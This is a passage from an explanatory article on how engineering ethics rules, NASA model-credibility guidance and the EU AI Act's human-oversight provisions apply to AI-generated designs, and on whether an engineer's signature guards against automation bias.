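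Software can fill in the limit and the amount, but judging the consequences requires knowing how the model behaves where nobody has tested it, and the company lacks that knowledge. At ten minutes each, 4,000 such judgments would take an engineer 667 hours. The company could reasonably put one general warning on the whole search and write individual assessments only for the finalists, since those are the results somebody will act on.

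The limits of the tested range are also hard to define. If a part has 20 independent features, each with a 95% chance of being within its tested range, only 36% of designs (0.95²⁰) are within range on all 20. With the stent's 1,650 values, practically every new design would be out of range on at least one. Engineers therefore have to define the range by a few quantities that govern the physics, such as the largest strain or the thinnest wall. If they overlook a quantity that matters, such as the sharpness of an inside corner, the software will label a design "in range" when it isn't.

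A finalist outside the domains of verification and validation could reach level 2 at most for its match with the proposed use, and only level 1 if it differs greatly from earlier designs. Building and measuring a few finalists after the search is probably the cheapest way to improve on that. The company needs a model that is accurate near the brackets it might build, not for all 5,000.

In a handbook, NASA (2026) explains how the standard applies to AI. A surrogate model used for a critical decision needs the same credibility assessment as any other model, and it inherits the limits of the simulator that produced its training data. Teams should test it on data they didn't use for training. If an AI system writes the inputs or automates a step, the assessment has to consider how that could affect the results, so an LLM that prepares input files is covered. NASA considers the standard less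 applicable to AI that doesn't help predict how the real system will behave, such as a chatbot used for support tasks.

The standard also requires reports to include the education, training and experience of the people who built and ran the model. This entry is awkward to fill in when an LLM did both, but it would at least show the decision maker whether anyone qualified had looked at the set-up.

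### Responsible charge

In the United States, a licensed engineer must seal many engineering documents before anyone can build from them. The engineer must have been in "responsible charge" of the work, which means directing it and answering for it.

The ethics board of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) applied this duty to AI in Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. The case describes an experienced environmental engineer whose mentor, who used to review drafts, had retired. The engineer used AI software to write a report on a groundwater contaminant, and an unfamiliar AI drafting tool to prepare plans for changes to groundwater infrastructure. The engineer checked the report thoroughly against journal articles but gave the plans only a cursory review. The client then found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features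 required by local regulations.

The board judged the engineer's work on the report partly ethical. The engineer was competent and had checked the text, but had uploaded the client's private information without permission and left out technical citations. The board did not object to the use of AI for the plans, but it found that the engineer had acted unethically by sealing them without properly directing and checking the tool's work, and so without being in responsible charge.

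NSPE defines responsible charge as active engagement "from conception to completion". Reviewing documents that somebody else has prepared, without involvement in the design, does not qualify. By that definition, an engineer who first sees a bracket design after it has been marked as passing is not in responsible charge, however carefully they check it. The researchers in the stent study came much closer, because they set the limits, the material law and the supports before the LLM proposed anything.

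The board compares using AI with directing an intern. The engineer should set guidelines and constraints for the solution, challenge the recommendations and understand the results. The board wants AI-generated work to receive at least as much scrutiny as human work. The case involved no simulator, so the board did not consider whether passing a simulation would justify a lighter review. Its reasoning suggests not, since it repeats an earlier ruling that technology must never replace engineering judgment. That ruling concerned a CD-ROM marketed as letting engineers who had never designed a highway do so by pointing and clicking.

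The opinion is less clear about disclosure. In its discussion, the board says AI shaped the documents so much that the engineer should have disclosed its use. But in its conclusions, the board finds no ethical obligation to tell the client unless the contract requires it, though it encourages engineers to consider doing so.

NSPE interprets its own code of ethics, while state boards license engineers and enforce the law. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors treats AI software as a tool and advises that neither the state's licensing acts nor its own rules directly ban it.

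Engineers and Geoscientists British Columbia, which regulates the profession in that Canadian province, requires a documented review of every structural design before construction by an experienced professional who had no part in preparing it. This applies regardless of how the designer worked, so an engineer who directs an AI's search for a design would need a different engineer to check the result.

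### Article 14 and design tools

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a "high-risk" AI system, usually the company that develops it, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, which the act mentions by name.

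Awareness of over-reliance is a modest goal, since instructions did not eliminate over-reliance in the studies that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the act's division of duties does not match the causes of the bias. A software company can display a warning, but the reviewer's employer decides how many designs must be reviewed and how quickly.

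Article 14 does not yet apply. The EU postponed the high-risk rules in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of those rules were due to start. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the new dates depend on why a system counts as high-risk.

| Reason for high-risk status | Old date | New date |
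|---|---|---|
| Use in a sensitive area listed in Annex III, such as employment or education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Part of a product covered by EU product-safety law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Most AI design tools will probably remain outside Article 14 even then, because engineering design is not one of the eight areas of use listed in Annex III. The list does include safety components used in managing and operating roads and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but designing a pipe is not part of managing or operating the network.

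The product-safety route covers AI systems that are regulated products, or safety components of such products, if the product needs an outside conformity assessment. An LLM that designs a bracket for a machine does not become a component of that machine. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also narrows the meaning of "safety component". An AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A system meant only for purposes such as automation or performance optimisation does not have a safety function, but according to the independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, it can still qualify as a safety component if its failure would endanger health or safety.

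Some cases are less clear. Software that designs an implant for a particular patient might itself count as a medical device, and could then be high-risk. An AI reviewer sold to catch dangerous designs has a safety purpose, but it is not obviously part of any product. The Commission consulted on draft guidelines for such classifications in May and June 2026, according to the law firm William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026).

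A finished stent or machine has to meet the safety rules for that type of product, whether a person or an AI designed it. Most of those rules require the manufacturer to show that the product is safe, but not that the engineer who approved it resisted automation bias.

### What a signature can carry

Supporters of requiring an engineer's signature want one identifiable person to answer for a design. That person has the training to judge the design, can refuse to approve it and, unlike an LLM, may lose a licence for approving it carelessly. Without a signature, the software company, the simulator's maker and the employer could each blame the others. NSPE (2023) wants to extend this model by holding people who design, develop or oversee AI systems that directly affect public safety to the standards of professional licensure.

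Critics object that requiring an engineer's signature doesn't give the engineer time to check the design. Suppose an engineer has to sign 20 designs a week and each takes eight hours to review properly, which adds up to 160 hours of work in a 40-hour week. The engineer can review five designs properly, or give each of the 20 a quarter of the time it needs. If one of them fails, the company can point to a responsible person who never had a realistic chance of finding the fault. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economics institute in Germany, warns in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people treat human oversight as a cure-all and stop worrying once somebody is looking.

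The best answer to the critics is that the engineer should refuse to sign the other 15 designs. The rule of responsible charge already forbids engineers from sealing work they did not direct, so the time limit is a reason to enforce the rule rather than abandon it. Engineers have also never rechecked every number. They seal the work of teams, relying on trained staff, agreed procedures and spot checks, and NSPE's board accepted this for computer-aided drafting in 1990.

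The critics' best reply is to the comparison with a team. Junior engineers can question a strange instruction and have professional duties of their own, but Claude rarely raised concerns unprompted in the particle-detector conversation. An employee also takes a risk by refusing to sign, especially when the last hundred designs from the same system turned out well.

Experiments partly support both sides. In a later version of their flight-task study, published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students they would have to account for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Those students made fewer automation errors, so personal responsibility can make people check more carefully. But the radiologists in the X-ray study followed a false "Abnormal" label more often when they thought the label would stay on file. If engineers expect blame mainly for overruling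 the AI, having to sign could make them defer to it more.

The critics are right that a signature is a poor safeguard when engineers have too much work to check the designs they sign. Unlike a simulator, though, a signature requirement gives one person the authority to stop a design. For that authority to mean much, the company has to match the number of designs to the hours available for review, and the engineer should state next to the signature what they checked. If each review takes eight hours, a company producing 20 designs a week would need four full-time reviewers or would have to release fewer designs.
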